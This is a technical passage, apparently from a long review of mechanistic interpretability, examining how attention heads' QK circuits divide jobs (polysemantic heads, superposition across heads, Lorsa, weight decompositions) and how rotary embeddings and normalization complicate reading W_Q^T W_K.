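The simplest of the three jobs, linking the two parts of a split year, had an unnoticed exception. QK attributions for the year examples paired a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for "1", as expected. But when Luger and colleagues tested every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. It failed for 13 of the 1,000 years, 1987 to 1999. Those years are probably much more common in modern text than most of the others, so the error isn't negligible. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown it, since both describe one example at a time.

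Polysemantic heads also appear outside Anthropic's models. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* mentions successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but also copy tokens and help with acronyms. It also cites an inspection of GPT-2's heads that failed to interpret more than 90% of them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a head with several functions in a four-layer transformer. It notes that removing such a head damages several unrelated abilities at once, so the experiment shows that the head matters but not which of its functions does.

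A head that does several jobs may still be fairly easy to separate into those jobs. A neuron in an MLP layer writes along only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart, which is called superposition. A head can write along as many directions as its OV circuit has dimensions. It could write "part of a year" along one and "second half of a word" along another, and later layers could read the two separately from this head alone. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. They have not determined whether this is true of the line-width head. If it is, one could separate its three jobs without looking at any other head.

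### One broad job or many narrow ones

The second head in the study selects answers to multiple-choice questions, where it attends to "correct answer" features. None of the text on which it is most active contains a multiple-choice question. This is to be expected, because such questions make up a small part of the data and a whole head is unlikely to handle only them.

The head is also active when the model classifies the sentiment of a passage and when it writes a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key token has features for content that the model has marked as relevant, the query token has features for being about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copies it. But the features differ. For example, the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. So the head might have one function that covers many situations, or many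 functions that happen to look alike.

Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's W_K and searched for other features that gave similar keys. The closest matches were other kinds of "relevant content", many of them unrelated to multiple choice. These features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but W_K maps them to nearly the same key. The toy head from "the dogs bark" would do the same if its key weights were changed from (0, 3, 0) to (3, 3, 0). Determiners and nouns would then have the same key, although their vectors are orthogonal. Verbs would attend to earlier determiners and nouns, and the head would give both the same score.

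By this test, the answer-selection head has one broad job. The result was different for the line-width head, where the features that gave keys similar to a year feature were all about years. Principal component analysis also gave a single continuous cloud for the answer-selection head, without clusters. Luger and colleagues guess that this head is monosemantic (has one job), but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they have no description of the head precise enough for a new example to contradict, since "attends to whatever is relevant" would fit almost any head.

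*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) finds heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 that serve several relations between words, sometimes across language pairs and grammatical problems. It calls these heads "general-purpose" and suggests that their outputs share a component useful for several tasks. A head can therefore perform a single function even if it appears in the circuits for several tasks.

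The fuzzy induction head is a clearer case of one job that looks like several. Literal induction matches a token with its earlier occurrence and attends to what came next. This head, from a middle layer, also attends from the end of "gleam" to the newline after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. In the main feature pair, the query feature is an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature is a newline after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the newline, as it would in a literal induction head. Only the QK circuit is fuzzy, and its rule is short when stated in terms of features: attend to what followed the last thing that resembled this one. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

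Luger and colleagues found these heads with an induction score, which averages a head's attention on ordinary text in cases where literal induction would apply. Heads in early layers mostly copy literally, while fuzzier matching is common in the middle layers. The score counts only matching tokens, so it is too low for fuzzy heads, and a catalog based on it would list some strong ones as weak induction heads.

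### Attention to the odd one out

The last of the four heads, also in a middle layer, attends mostly between names of places, people and teams, but it doesn't always link the most closely related names. It attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", even though the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. When Luger and colleagues wrote their own sentences, the head attended from "Madrid" to "Messi", who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to "Modrić", who did.

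They then generated 185 sentences, each of which lists five cities and places them all in one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20% of the time.

The QK matrix produces this effect by lowering the scores of matching pairs, which Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression. They subtracted the average over countries and the average over cities, then compared each country's query with the cities' keys. The mean cosine was −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before W_Q and W_K, the mean cosine between a country and its own cities is +0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

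The foreign city can get the most attention without a positive score, because the softmax weighs each city's score against the others. Suppose the four domestic cities score −2 each and the foreign one scores 0. If these were the only tokens available, the foreign city would get 0.65 of the attention and each of the others 0.09. Someone who saw only the attention pattern would look for a feature of the foreign city that raises its score, when the cause is that the head lowers the scores of the other four.

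On ordinary text the pattern is much harder to recognize. In one passage, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest QK attribution was between an "Ivory Coast" feature at the query and a "Zambia" feature at "a". The passage is about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes Zambian features at "a", where the later head reads them as part of its key. This is K-composition, and nobody could have read the rule from the tokens, because the connection to Zambia is only in the vector at "a".

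To test this, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27, well above 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts, but far below 0.87. Being a different country therefore accounts for only part of the attention from "Ivory". Some of the head's other examples link places within one region, and some don't involve places at all. So Luger and colleagues think they have found one part of what the head does with places, and that it doesn't separate as cleanly as the three jobs of the line-width head.

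### How a job can need two heads

A job can also be too large for one head. As the skip-trigram bugs showed, a single head can't learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also favoring "keep … in bay". *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* studies the case where such phrases with the same first word outnumber the heads, so not every phrase can have its own head.

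The following invented example has two heads and three phrases, the third being "keep … on track". Head A gives "keep" all its attention from "in", none from "at" and 0.7 from "on". Head B gives it none from "in", all from "at" and 0.7 from "on". Full attention to "keep" raises "mind" by 4 and "track" by 2.8 through head A, and "bay" by 4 and "track" by 2.8 through head B. The two heads together then raise the possible next words by these amounts:

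| Current token | "mind" | "bay" | "track" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| "at" | 0 | 4 | 2.8 |
| "on" | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The right word has the highest value in every row, so two heads can handle three phrases, though with some interference. But neither head alone has learned "on track". After "on", head A raises "mind" by 2.8 and "track" by only 2.0, while head B raises "bay" by 2.8 and "track" by only 2.0. Someone reading head A alone would conclude that it has learned the mistake "keep … on mind". This is attention superposition, in which one job is spread over several heads that each take part in other jobs too.

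A toy model can easily seem to show superposition across heads when it doesn't. In an early example from Anthropic, two heads together learned a set of phrases, but further study of a simpler version showed that one head wrote a prediction and the other canceled it whenever the earlier token was the wrong one. The researchers concluded that this was more like building a complex feature out of simple ones than like superposition.

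Theory also gives a reason to expect models to divide jobs among heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) studies how many relations the queries and keys can represent, and constructs attention layers that split the work over many small heads to reduce interference. This would help explain why many small heads work well in practice, until the heads become too small for their rank. The paper shows that spreading a job across heads can be useful, but doesn't establish whether trained models do so.

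### Transcoders limited to one head

The first broad test on a real model came from Jermyn and colleagues, who trained multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer transformer. These imitate an attention layer instead of an MLP layer, so their features also have to move between positions. If feature f has strength a_f(j) at position j, its strength after moving to position i is

Σ_j A_f(i,j) a_f(j), where A_f(i,j) = Σ_h w_(f,h) A_h(i,j)

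Here A_h is the attention pattern of head h in the original model. Each feature f has its own learned weights w_(f,h), so it can use one head or any mixture of heads.

With 100,000 features, many of the resulting patterns were easy to describe. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

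Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated, as one would expect if each head's pattern mixes several functions. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

The comparison shows that mixtures of heads describe the layer more compactly, but this doesn't mean the individual heads are hard to interpret. A common kind of feature in these transcoders attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. No single head can do that, because attention weights are never negative, so a one-head version has to use two features. Still, the two heads that produce the combined feature could each follow a simple rule.

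Jermyn and colleagues also looked for attention features that span layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of all the heads in layers 4 and 10 together, and compared it with two autoencoders trained on one layer each. The joint version needed about half as many active features for the same error, which they consider significant evidence for cross-layer attention features. Some of the reduction would probably occur even without such features, because the residual stream carries many of the same features to both layers. Two separate autoencoders have to represent each shared feature twice, even if the heads in the two layers do unrelated things with it.

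By 2026 Anthropic had become more cautious in its claims. Luger and colleagues, who include Jermyn, still suspect that some attention tasks are spread over several heads, but say they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Earlier toy models, including Anthropic's own, may not reflect what real heads do.

### Thousands of small heads

Multi-token transcoders use the original heads' attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried a more ambitious approach, training a many-headed "attention replacement layer" with a nuclear-norm penalty to imitate an existing layer. Each head was meant to have its own QK and OV circuits and, ideally, one function.

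The project stalled for practical reasons. Running so many heads efficiently was difficult. The training had many adjustable settings and several possible loss functions, with no clear metric for comparing the results, so it was hard to find out why the heads came out messy. Jermyn and colleagues still think the approach can probably be made to work, though not easily.

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, made a similar idea trainable by simplifying it. Researchers at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads, with only a few dozen to about a hundred active at any position. Each small head reads one number from the attended token and writes it along one direction, so its OV circuit has rank one. Groups of these heads share a QK circuit, because separate ones would take too many parameters.

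| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Query and key dimensions | 64 | 128 |

The researchers wanted the QK circuits to be rank one too, but performance dropped markedly as they reduced the number of dimensions, especially below that of the original heads. They suggest that the QK side of an attentional job may really be multidimensional. Jermyn and colleagues likewise had trouble rebuilding attention patterns from rank-one QK terms.

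Lorsa recovered several known kinds of head in Pythia, including induction, successor and copy-suppression heads, usually as narrower versions. One unit performs induction only for "you", and others only for last names or abbreviations. In Llama, a group of units handles arithmetic. Three of them respond to the first number in "36+62=". One is active if the number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that activates all three.

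Lorsa's units are about as interpretable as features from sparse autoencoders, judged by how well a language model could describe them. Lorsa scored higher in six of 24 comparisons, lower in three and about the same in 15. Its units also have the advantage that one can examine where they attend.

About 25% of the units drew on more than one original head, so most were mainly in one head. Even the units that were spread out may be less mysterious than they seem. The "you" unit, for example, is split almost equally between two heads in the same layer, but both are induction heads, and a researcher could have understood each separately.

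The 25% figure also depends on what counts as a unit. Luger and colleagues object that a copying induction head does one job with a high-rank OV circuit, which a method with rank-one outputs must split into many units. If a layer has one large job in one head and 20 small jobs in several heads, the method could find a hundred units for the large job and 20 for the small ones. The 25% therefore can't be read as a share of the model's jobs.

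Lorsa has other weaknesses, particularly on the QK side. Units that share a QK circuit sometimes have no clear relation, so it is doubtful that they can be interpreted independently. Most units were inactive despite attempts to tune the training. The researchers also looked for units connected by Q- or K-composition but found none. Still, the method is available in a public tool, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, which draws graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that show Lorsa units beside MLP features.

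### Splitting the weights across heads

Multi-token transcoders and Lorsa train new components to imitate a layer's output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the original weights, writing each weight matrix in a model as a sum of rank-one parts, u_c v_c^T. Each part reads from the direction v_c and writes to the direction u_c. A matrix can have more parts than dimensions, so the parts, unlike singular directions, can represent features in superposition.

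Many sums of parts give the same matrix, and the training chooses among them by testing which parts can be removed. For each input, a second network estimates which parts the model needs. The training keeps this set small, then switches off the other parts, fully or partly, and requires the model's output to stay the same. An adversarial search chooses some of these removals by looking for the combination that changes the output most. This should expose any part that seems unnecessary only because another part compensates for it.

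For attention layers, Bushnaq and colleagues stack the W_Q matrices of all the heads in a layer and decompose them together, and do the same for W_K. A part can then extend over several heads. Multiplying the two sums gives the QK matrix of head h, leaving out the rotation that rotary embeddings add:

W_QK^h = Σ_c Σ_c' v_(Q,c) (u_(Q,c)^h · u_(K,c')^h) v_(K,c')^T

Each pair of reading directions is the same in every head, and only the number in the middle, the pair's strength, depends on the head. Each pair is therefore one kind of match between a query token and a key token. For example, a pair that matches "verb" with "noun" might have strength 6 in one head, 2 in another and 0 in the rest.

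The decomposed model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its second layer has 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, which makes 720 possible pairs, but only a few of these pairs matter for any one behavior.

One pair, query part 316 and key part 329, produces attention to the previous token. The query part is active on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%. Their interaction is strong over short distances and weak or negative over longer ones. It is present in the obvious previous-token head, which gives that token about 60% of its attention, but also in most other heads of the layer.

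When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query part made no visible difference. The same query part also works with other key parts, so this experiment alone doesn't single out the pair. But subtracting only the pair's contribution from the scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens in all these heads. The previous-token head, often people's first example of a head with a simple rule, looks in this model more like the place where a rule shared by the whole layer is strongest.

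The same query part also combines with key part 119 to direct attention to the most recent syntactic boundary. Key part 119 is active on about 16% of tokens, including punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". With this pair, two heads attend a few tokens back and one attends much further back, while in the previous-token head the pair mainly increases a boundary token's attention to itself. The previous-token head therefore contributes to at least two functions, each of which involves several heads.

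Query part 308, by contrast, is mostly in one head, with a smaller share in a second. It is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matches one key part that is active on "it" and another that is active on "there", "here" and "it", so the head attends from "is" to "it" in "it is". This rule is too broad, because a verb may also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The decomposition shows directly how heads share a QK job, but it doesn't fully explain the model. With all the parts active, the prediction loss is 2.72, close to the original 2.71. Keeping only the parts that the second network marks as needed raises the loss to 2.94, and the original model had already beaten that after about 12% of its training. The parts hold up reasonably well when the search for damaging removals runs for about 20 steps, but fail completely at 160. Some parts marked as unnecessary must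 therefore affect the model's predictions.

It is also unclear whether the method of Bushnaq and colleagues works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reports a test in which a language model saw four passages on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. For parts from one MLP matrix of Gemma-2-2B, Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.20, which is chance. The paper's own method, which ties each part to a learned feature of the activations, scored 0.62. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method and covers an MLP matrix, so it is weak evidence about QK circuits, but a score at chance is still a serious concern.

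Cao and colleagues applied their method to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small and found parts that handle duplicate names, induction and S-inhibition inside the heads where earlier research had located these functions. Their graph connects parts of heads instead of whole heads, but it has the same outline as the graph from earlier work on single heads.

### Each head has its own softmax

A head adds up all the terms in each token's score before applying its softmax, so the effect of any part of the QK matrix on attention depends on the other terms. Suppose the same pair of parts adds 3 to a token's score in two heads, the score is otherwise 0, and nine other tokens are available. If those nine all score 0 in the first head, the token gets 0.69 of the attention. If one of them scores 5 in the second head because of some other pair, and the other eight still score 0, the token gets only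 0.11.

For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues have to rescale interaction strengths within each head before comparing them between heads. You can describe the match between two tokens without mentioning a head, but how much attention it produces depends on what else the head responds to.

Some rules may exist only at the level of the head. For example, a head could attend to a name if there is one and otherwise to the last newline, by scoring names higher than newlines. This priority depends on how the two scores compare, so studying either the name pair or the newline pair alone can't reveal it. Luger and colleagues don't know how common such priorities are, because they have studied only one pair of tokens at a time.

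The softmax applies to one query at a time, so two jobs in a head compete only when they are active for the same query. Competition therefore doesn't make every polysemantic head a single unit. The line-width head links "776" to "1" in one row of the pattern and a newline to a newline in another. These two jobs never compete, since a token can't be both the end of a year and a newline. But the pairs for previous tokens and syntax boundaries both use a query part that is active almost everywhere, so they compete in nearly every row, and you can't predict the attention from either one without accounting for the other.

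Many heads are close enough to having a single purpose that the head is a useful unit in practice. Induction heads and GPT-2's copy-suppression head are examples, and the Lorsa paper notes that induction is mostly carried out by single heads. But people noticed these heads because they were easy to describe, so they don't show what a typical head is like. Attempts to interpret most of GPT-2's heads have failed, which suggests that a typical head is harder to describe.

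### Experiments that could decide it

Luger and colleagues propose a direct test of whether one head has several jobs. For a head like the line-width head, the test is to find weights for three separate heads that each do one of its jobs, then check that together they reproduce the original head's output. Each replacement would have its own softmax, so it would have to write almost nothing at positions that belong to the other two jobs, perhaps by attending to a sink. If suppressing the replacements' output at those positions takes a lot of extra machinery, the three jobs were less separate than the clusters suggest.

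Supporting the opposite claim requires an example, from a real language model, of a job that can't be identified from any single head but is clear from several heads together. The two induction heads behind Lorsa's "you" unit wouldn't qualify, because each makes sense alone. A good candidate would resemble "keep … on track" in the invented example, where each head alone predicts the wrong word. Luger and colleagues suggest looking among weak activations, since a head may have an obvious job where it attends strongly and contribute to a hidden one where it attends weakly.

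Researchers could also compare the units by how well rules written for them predict a layer's attention patterns on new text. They would write a rule for each head, each Lorsa unit and each pair of weight parts in that layer, keeping the three sets of rules the same total length. The line-width head would make a good first case, because its three jobs and the exception after 1986 are known.

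## How far does W_Q^T W_K alone fix the attention pattern?

Token tables, singular directions, feature pairs and weight parts are all ways to interpret a score of the form x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j, where a single matrix connects two residual vectors. Most current language models also rotate queries and keys according to position, rescale vectors and often share keys between heads. The softmax then normalizes each score against the others in its row. Some of these steps barely affect an interpretation of the QK matrix, while others make it wrong for certain distances or texts.

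### One matrix for each distance

W_Q^T W_K contains no information about word order, so position has to enter the score some other way. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, compares three ways of adding it. The original transformer adds a position vector to each embedding, which gives the score extra terms but leaves the matrix the same at every distance. A method called ALiBi subtracts μ(i − j) from the score, where μ is a fixed number for each head, and it also leaves the matrix alone. Rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, put position inside the matrix:

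score(i,j) = x_i^T W_Q^T R_τ W_K x_j / √d_head, with τ = i − j

R_τ is a rotation that depends only on the distance τ. It takes the query and key coordinates two at a time, and each pair of coordinates turns at its own rate g. For one pair, R_τ has the rows (cos gτ, sin gτ) and (−sin gτ, cos gτ), so the pair contributes

cos(gτ) (q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2) + sin(gτ) (q_1 k_2 − q_2 k_1)

In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

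To see what this does to a reading, take the head from "the dogs bark" and give it a second key coordinate that reads "name" with weight 3. The first key coordinate still reads "noun" with weight 3, and the first query coordinate still reads "verb" with weight 2. Suppose the pair turns by a quarter circle every 100 tokens, roughly the rate of the thirtieth of the 64 pairs in a head with 128 dimensions. A verb then gives these scores:

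| Distance in tokens | Score of a noun | Score of a name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 | −6 | 0 |

The head reads "verb" on the query side and "noun" and "name" on the key side at every distance, and only the pairing between them changes. W_Q^T W_K is the matrix for distance 0, so someone who looked at it alone would conclude that verbs attend to nouns, which is wrong 100 tokens back and the opposite of what happens 200 tokens back.

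If W_Q and W_K have full rank, the matrix for every distance has rank d_head and reads from the same two subspaces, because a rotation is invertible. But the singular directions can change completely with distance. In the example, the key-side direction is "noun" at distance 0 and "name" at distance 100.

How much this matters depends on how fast the pair turns. If it turned by 1 radian per token, a noun's score would be 3.2, −2.5 and −5.9 at distances of 1, 2 and 3 tokens. At 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the score would still be 5.97 at a distance of 1,000 tokens. A single matrix therefore describes the slow pairs well in short texts, but it describes the fast pairs poorly in texts of any length.

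### Fast pairs for position, slow pairs for content

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, measured which pairs Google's Gemma 7B uses. Each head has 128 pairs. They measured the average length of the query and of the key within each pair, since the product of the two lengths limits how much the pair can contribute to a score. On ten quotations from Shakespeare, most of the length was in the slowest pairs. The first and last layers used the fast pairs more than the other layers did. Two heads in the first layer stood out for their use of the fast pairs, and both attended purely by position, one to the current token and the other to the previous one.

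Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with no positional encoding can't learn either pattern, whereas a head with rotary embeddings can make both arbitrarily sharp. To attend to the previous token, the head can give every token the same key and use that key, rotated by one step, as every query. At distance τ, a pair with rate g then contributes c · cos(g(τ − 1)), which is largest when τ = 1. One pair isn't enough, because with g = 1 a token 7 positions back still gets 0.96c, as 6 radians is almost a full circle. The next pair in a 128-dimensional head rotates by about 0.87 radians per token and gives that token only 0.47c, so the pairs together distinguish the two distances much better. Gemma's positional heads look very similar to this construction. A token table wouldn't show what such a head attends to, because every pair of tokens has the same entry and the pattern comes entirely from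 the rotation.

Distance barely affects the slow pairs, so Barbero and colleagues suspect that they carry content. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. They gave models from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families a list of 256 people and their favorite colors, followed by a question about one person, and swapped stretches of the list. The attention weights stay where they were if a head attends by position, but move with the text if it attends by content, which they call symbolic behavior. Slow pairs were associated with symbolic heads and moderately fast pairs with positional heads. In small one-head models, they also controlled which rates were available. A head with only slow pairs did badly on a positional task, and a head with only fast pairs did badly on a symbolic one.

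Urrutia and colleagues disagree with Barbero and colleagues about the fastest pairs. In Urrutia and colleagues' tests, these pairs scored high on both measures, which they prove can happen only when attention is nearly uniform, whereas Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B builds its sharpest positional heads from them. The disagreement may arise because Urrutia and colleagues average attention over blocks of text. The effect of a fast pair rises and falls within a few tokens, so much of it would average out. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on image generation that first examines a language model, has evidence for Barbero and colleagues' view. In the strongest previous-token head of Qwen3-4B, the fast pairs select the position and the slow pairs respond mainly to content.

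A head doesn't always fall into one class. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start of the text. Its fast pairs help find the apostrophe, and Barbero and colleagues believe that a band of slow pairs handles the start token. For random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance, and for any query and any distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance. Barbero and colleagues therefore reject the common belief that rotary embeddings simply make attention fade with distance.

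Even the slow pairs stop matching content reliably over long enough distances. At 1/10,000 of a radian per token, a pair turns half a circle after about 31,000 tokens, so a pair that made verbs attend to nouns now makes them avoid nouns. Barbero and colleagues prove that matching by content with a single pair can't work reliably in arbitrarily long texts. They think this is why Llama 3 slowed its slowest pairs to about 1/500,000 of a radian per token, so that half a circle takes about 1.6 million tokens.

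They then trained 2-billion-parameter models without rotation in the slowest quarter of the pairs. Perplexity fell slightly on Wikipedia text, from 4.46 to 4.44, and hardly changed on a second dataset. This suggests that the slow pairs don't need rotation. It is weak evidence that they carry content, because removing rotation from the fastest quarter instead left perplexity at 4.46 on Wikipedia and raised it only from 6.44 to 6.47 on the other dataset. The models also handled at most about 8,000 tokens, too few to test the claim about long texts.

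Some models leave part of each query and key unrotated from the start. As *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the unrotated coordinates match content independently of position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes rotating only the last 64 dimensions of each query and key. Writing c for the unrotated coordinates and r for the rotated ones, the matrix for distance τ is

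W_(Q,c)^T W_(K,c) + W_(Q,r)^T R_τ W_(K,r)

The first term is an ordinary QK matrix, and everything one can do with a single matrix applies to it at any distance.

### Singular directions after rotation

Using singular directions in a rotary model requires either a separate matrix for each distance between tokens or token vectors that depend on position. Franco and Crovella's first tracing method used separate matrices. ACC++, the revised method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead multiplies each residual vector by a matrix that depends on the token's position. The plain W_Q^T W_K then gives the exact score, so each head needs only one decomposition. This works if W_Q and W_K have full rank and aren't close to rank-deficient, which holds in the models that the paper studies.

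In the exact score, a singular direction applies to a token after its rotation, so a label for that direction can be right at some positions and wrong at others. In the toy head with two key coordinates, the direction that picks out "noun" at one position picks out "name" 100 tokens later. ACC++ found the most describable signals in GPT-2, the only one of its three models without rotary embeddings. The models differ in other ways too, so this is at most a hint that rotation makes labeling harder.

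Rotation also gives query and key coordinates a little meaning of their own. Without it, any invertible matrix M can mix all of a head's coordinates and leave its scores unchanged. Rotation requires M to preserve the scores at every distance, which *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) finds leaves only one rotation and one rescaling within each pair of coordinates. By the count in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), this reduces the free parameters in M from 16,384 to 128 for a head with 128 dimensions. A single coordinate still means nothing alone, but each pair always rotates at its own fixed rate.

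The remaining rescaling can make a pair's queries longer and its keys shorter, so only the product of the two lengths is meaningful. Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths separately, but found both concentrated in the slow pairs, so their product must be concentrated there too.

### Normalization before the projections

Before a head reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector at each position, usually with a step called RMSNorm. It divides the vector by r, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains, the score without rotation is

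x_i^T G W_Q^T W_K G x_j / (r_i r_j √d_head)

The gains are constants, so a reader can multiply them into the QK matrix once. The factor 1/r_i is the same for the whole row, so it can't change which key ranks first, but 1/r_j differs between keys and can.

Suppose "dogs" and "cat" both have a "noun" component of 1, and "cat" also has a component of √3 in a direction the head doesn't read. The vector for "cat" is then twice as long, so after normalization its "noun" component is half that of "dogs". If "dogs" scores 6 from "bark", "cat" scores 3, and "dogs" gets about 20 times as much attention, even though the two words differ only in a direction the head doesn't read. A low-rank head therefore ignores most directions of the residual stream only before normalization. Adding a vector in an ignored direction doesn't change the unnormalized score, but normalization then shrinks every other component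 at that position.

For a fixed text, the values of r are known, so a score still splits exactly into contributions from feature pairs. The split is less reliable for predicting the effect of removing a feature, because the removal also changes r.

### Dividing by the size of queries and keys

Many recent models normalize a second time, after the projections. During training, queries and keys can grow until the scores are large enough to make training unstable. Query-key normalization, or QK-Norm, prevents this by dividing each query and each key by its own size. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, explain what the division removes. A dot product is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

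q_i · k_j = ‖q_i‖ ‖k_j‖ cos θ_ij

Every score in row i has the same factor ‖q_i‖. Tripling the query's length triples all the scores and the gaps between them, so the pattern gets sharper but the order stays the same. A key's length affects only that key's scores, so it can change which key gets the most attention.

For example, suppose the query has length 1. Key A has length 4 and a cosine of 0.5 with the query, and key B has length 2 and a cosine of 0.9. Their scores are 2 and 1.8, so A gets 0.55 of the attention. If the query has length 3, the scores are 6 and 5.4, and A's share rises to 0.65. If the query stays at length 1 but key B is three times as long, B scores 5.4 and gets 0.97 of the attention. If all the vectors are normalized to length 1, the scores equal the cosines, and B gets more attention than A whatever the original lengths were.

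QK-Norm usually takes the form of RMSNorm, with learned gains again. Leaving out rotation and a tiny constant, the score becomes

√d_head · x_i^T W_Q^T D W_K x_j / (‖W_Q x_i‖ ‖W_K x_j‖)

where the diagonal matrix D holds the products of the query and key gains. The matrix to read is now W_Q^T D W_K, and even that doesn't settle the pattern. The length of a key depends on W_K alone, so two heads with the same product can rank the same tokens differently. The earlier result that the product keeps everything that matters about W_Q and W_K doesn't hold for these models.

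In the one-dimensional toy head, normalization reduces each key to its sign, because it divides a single number by its absolute value. A "the" that has picked up 0.1 of "noun" through superposition would get the same key as "dogs". Real heads have many more dimensions, so a small component usually stays small next to the rest of the key. But normalization still scales a key that is weak overall up to full strength, and a table of unnormalized scores would not show that.

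Tao and colleagues tested whether models use the length of keys by swapping lengths between different texts while leaving directions unchanged. This raised the prediction loss by 0.188 in a standard model with 190 million parameters, but by only 0.00012 in one with QK-Norm, which had already made the lengths nearly equal. So the standard model relies on key length, and an interpretation based only on directions would miss part of how it attends. Letting key length vary freely doesn't seem necessary for good performance, though, since at 7 billion parameters the validation loss was 2.89 with standard attention and 2.90 with QK-Norm.

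Tao and colleagues name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models with QK-Norm. The DeepSeek-V4 report also describes it, with an RMSNorm on each query head and on the single key that the heads share. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes normalizing each head separately from normalizing the queries or keys of all heads in a layer together, and says several recent open model families do the latter. Joint normalization makes each head's scores depend on the other heads. If two heads have keys of length 3 and 4 at some token, their combined length is 5, and normalization shrinks the first key to length 0.6. If the second head's key is zero at another token, the first key has length 1 there. The first head then attends more to the second token because of the other head's keys, not because of its own QK matrix.

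To control the scores, *QUEST* (2026) normalizes only the keys, so a query's length still affects how sharply it attends. It reports stable training on image models. Tao and colleagues propose a more drastic change, building queries and keys from sines and cosines of learned mixtures of the residual vector. Their models reached a lower loss than models with standard attention or QK-Norm. If this method were widely adopted, QK matrices could no longer be read as they are now, because a score would no longer be a sum over pairs of residual-stream directions.

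### Shared and compressed keys

A model generating text has to store the keys of all earlier tokens. Grouped-query attention makes this store smaller by sharing one W_K among several query heads, so the QK matrix of head h is W_(Q,h)^T W_K. Each matrix still has rank at most d_head. Four separate heads with 128 dimensions each could together read up to 512 directions on the key side, while four heads in one group read at most 128, and none of the four can use differences between tokens that the shared W_K discards.

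This makes the circuits easier to read, because the key side of a group needs only one description and the heads differ only in which queries go with which keys. If the shared key has only one dimension, and it measures how noun-like a token is, every head in the group has to rank the tokens by that measure, in ascending or descending order. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for changes of basis that leave a model's output the same, likewise treats the stored keys and values as belonging to a group rather than a head.

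Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one compressed vector per token instead. A matrix W_D compresses the residual vector, and each head has its own matrix W_U that rebuilds a key from the result. Rotation would get in the way of this scheme, so position enters through a separate term with its own small matrices P_Q and P_K:

x_i^T W_Q^T W_U W_D x_j + x_i^T P_Q^T R_τ P_K x_j

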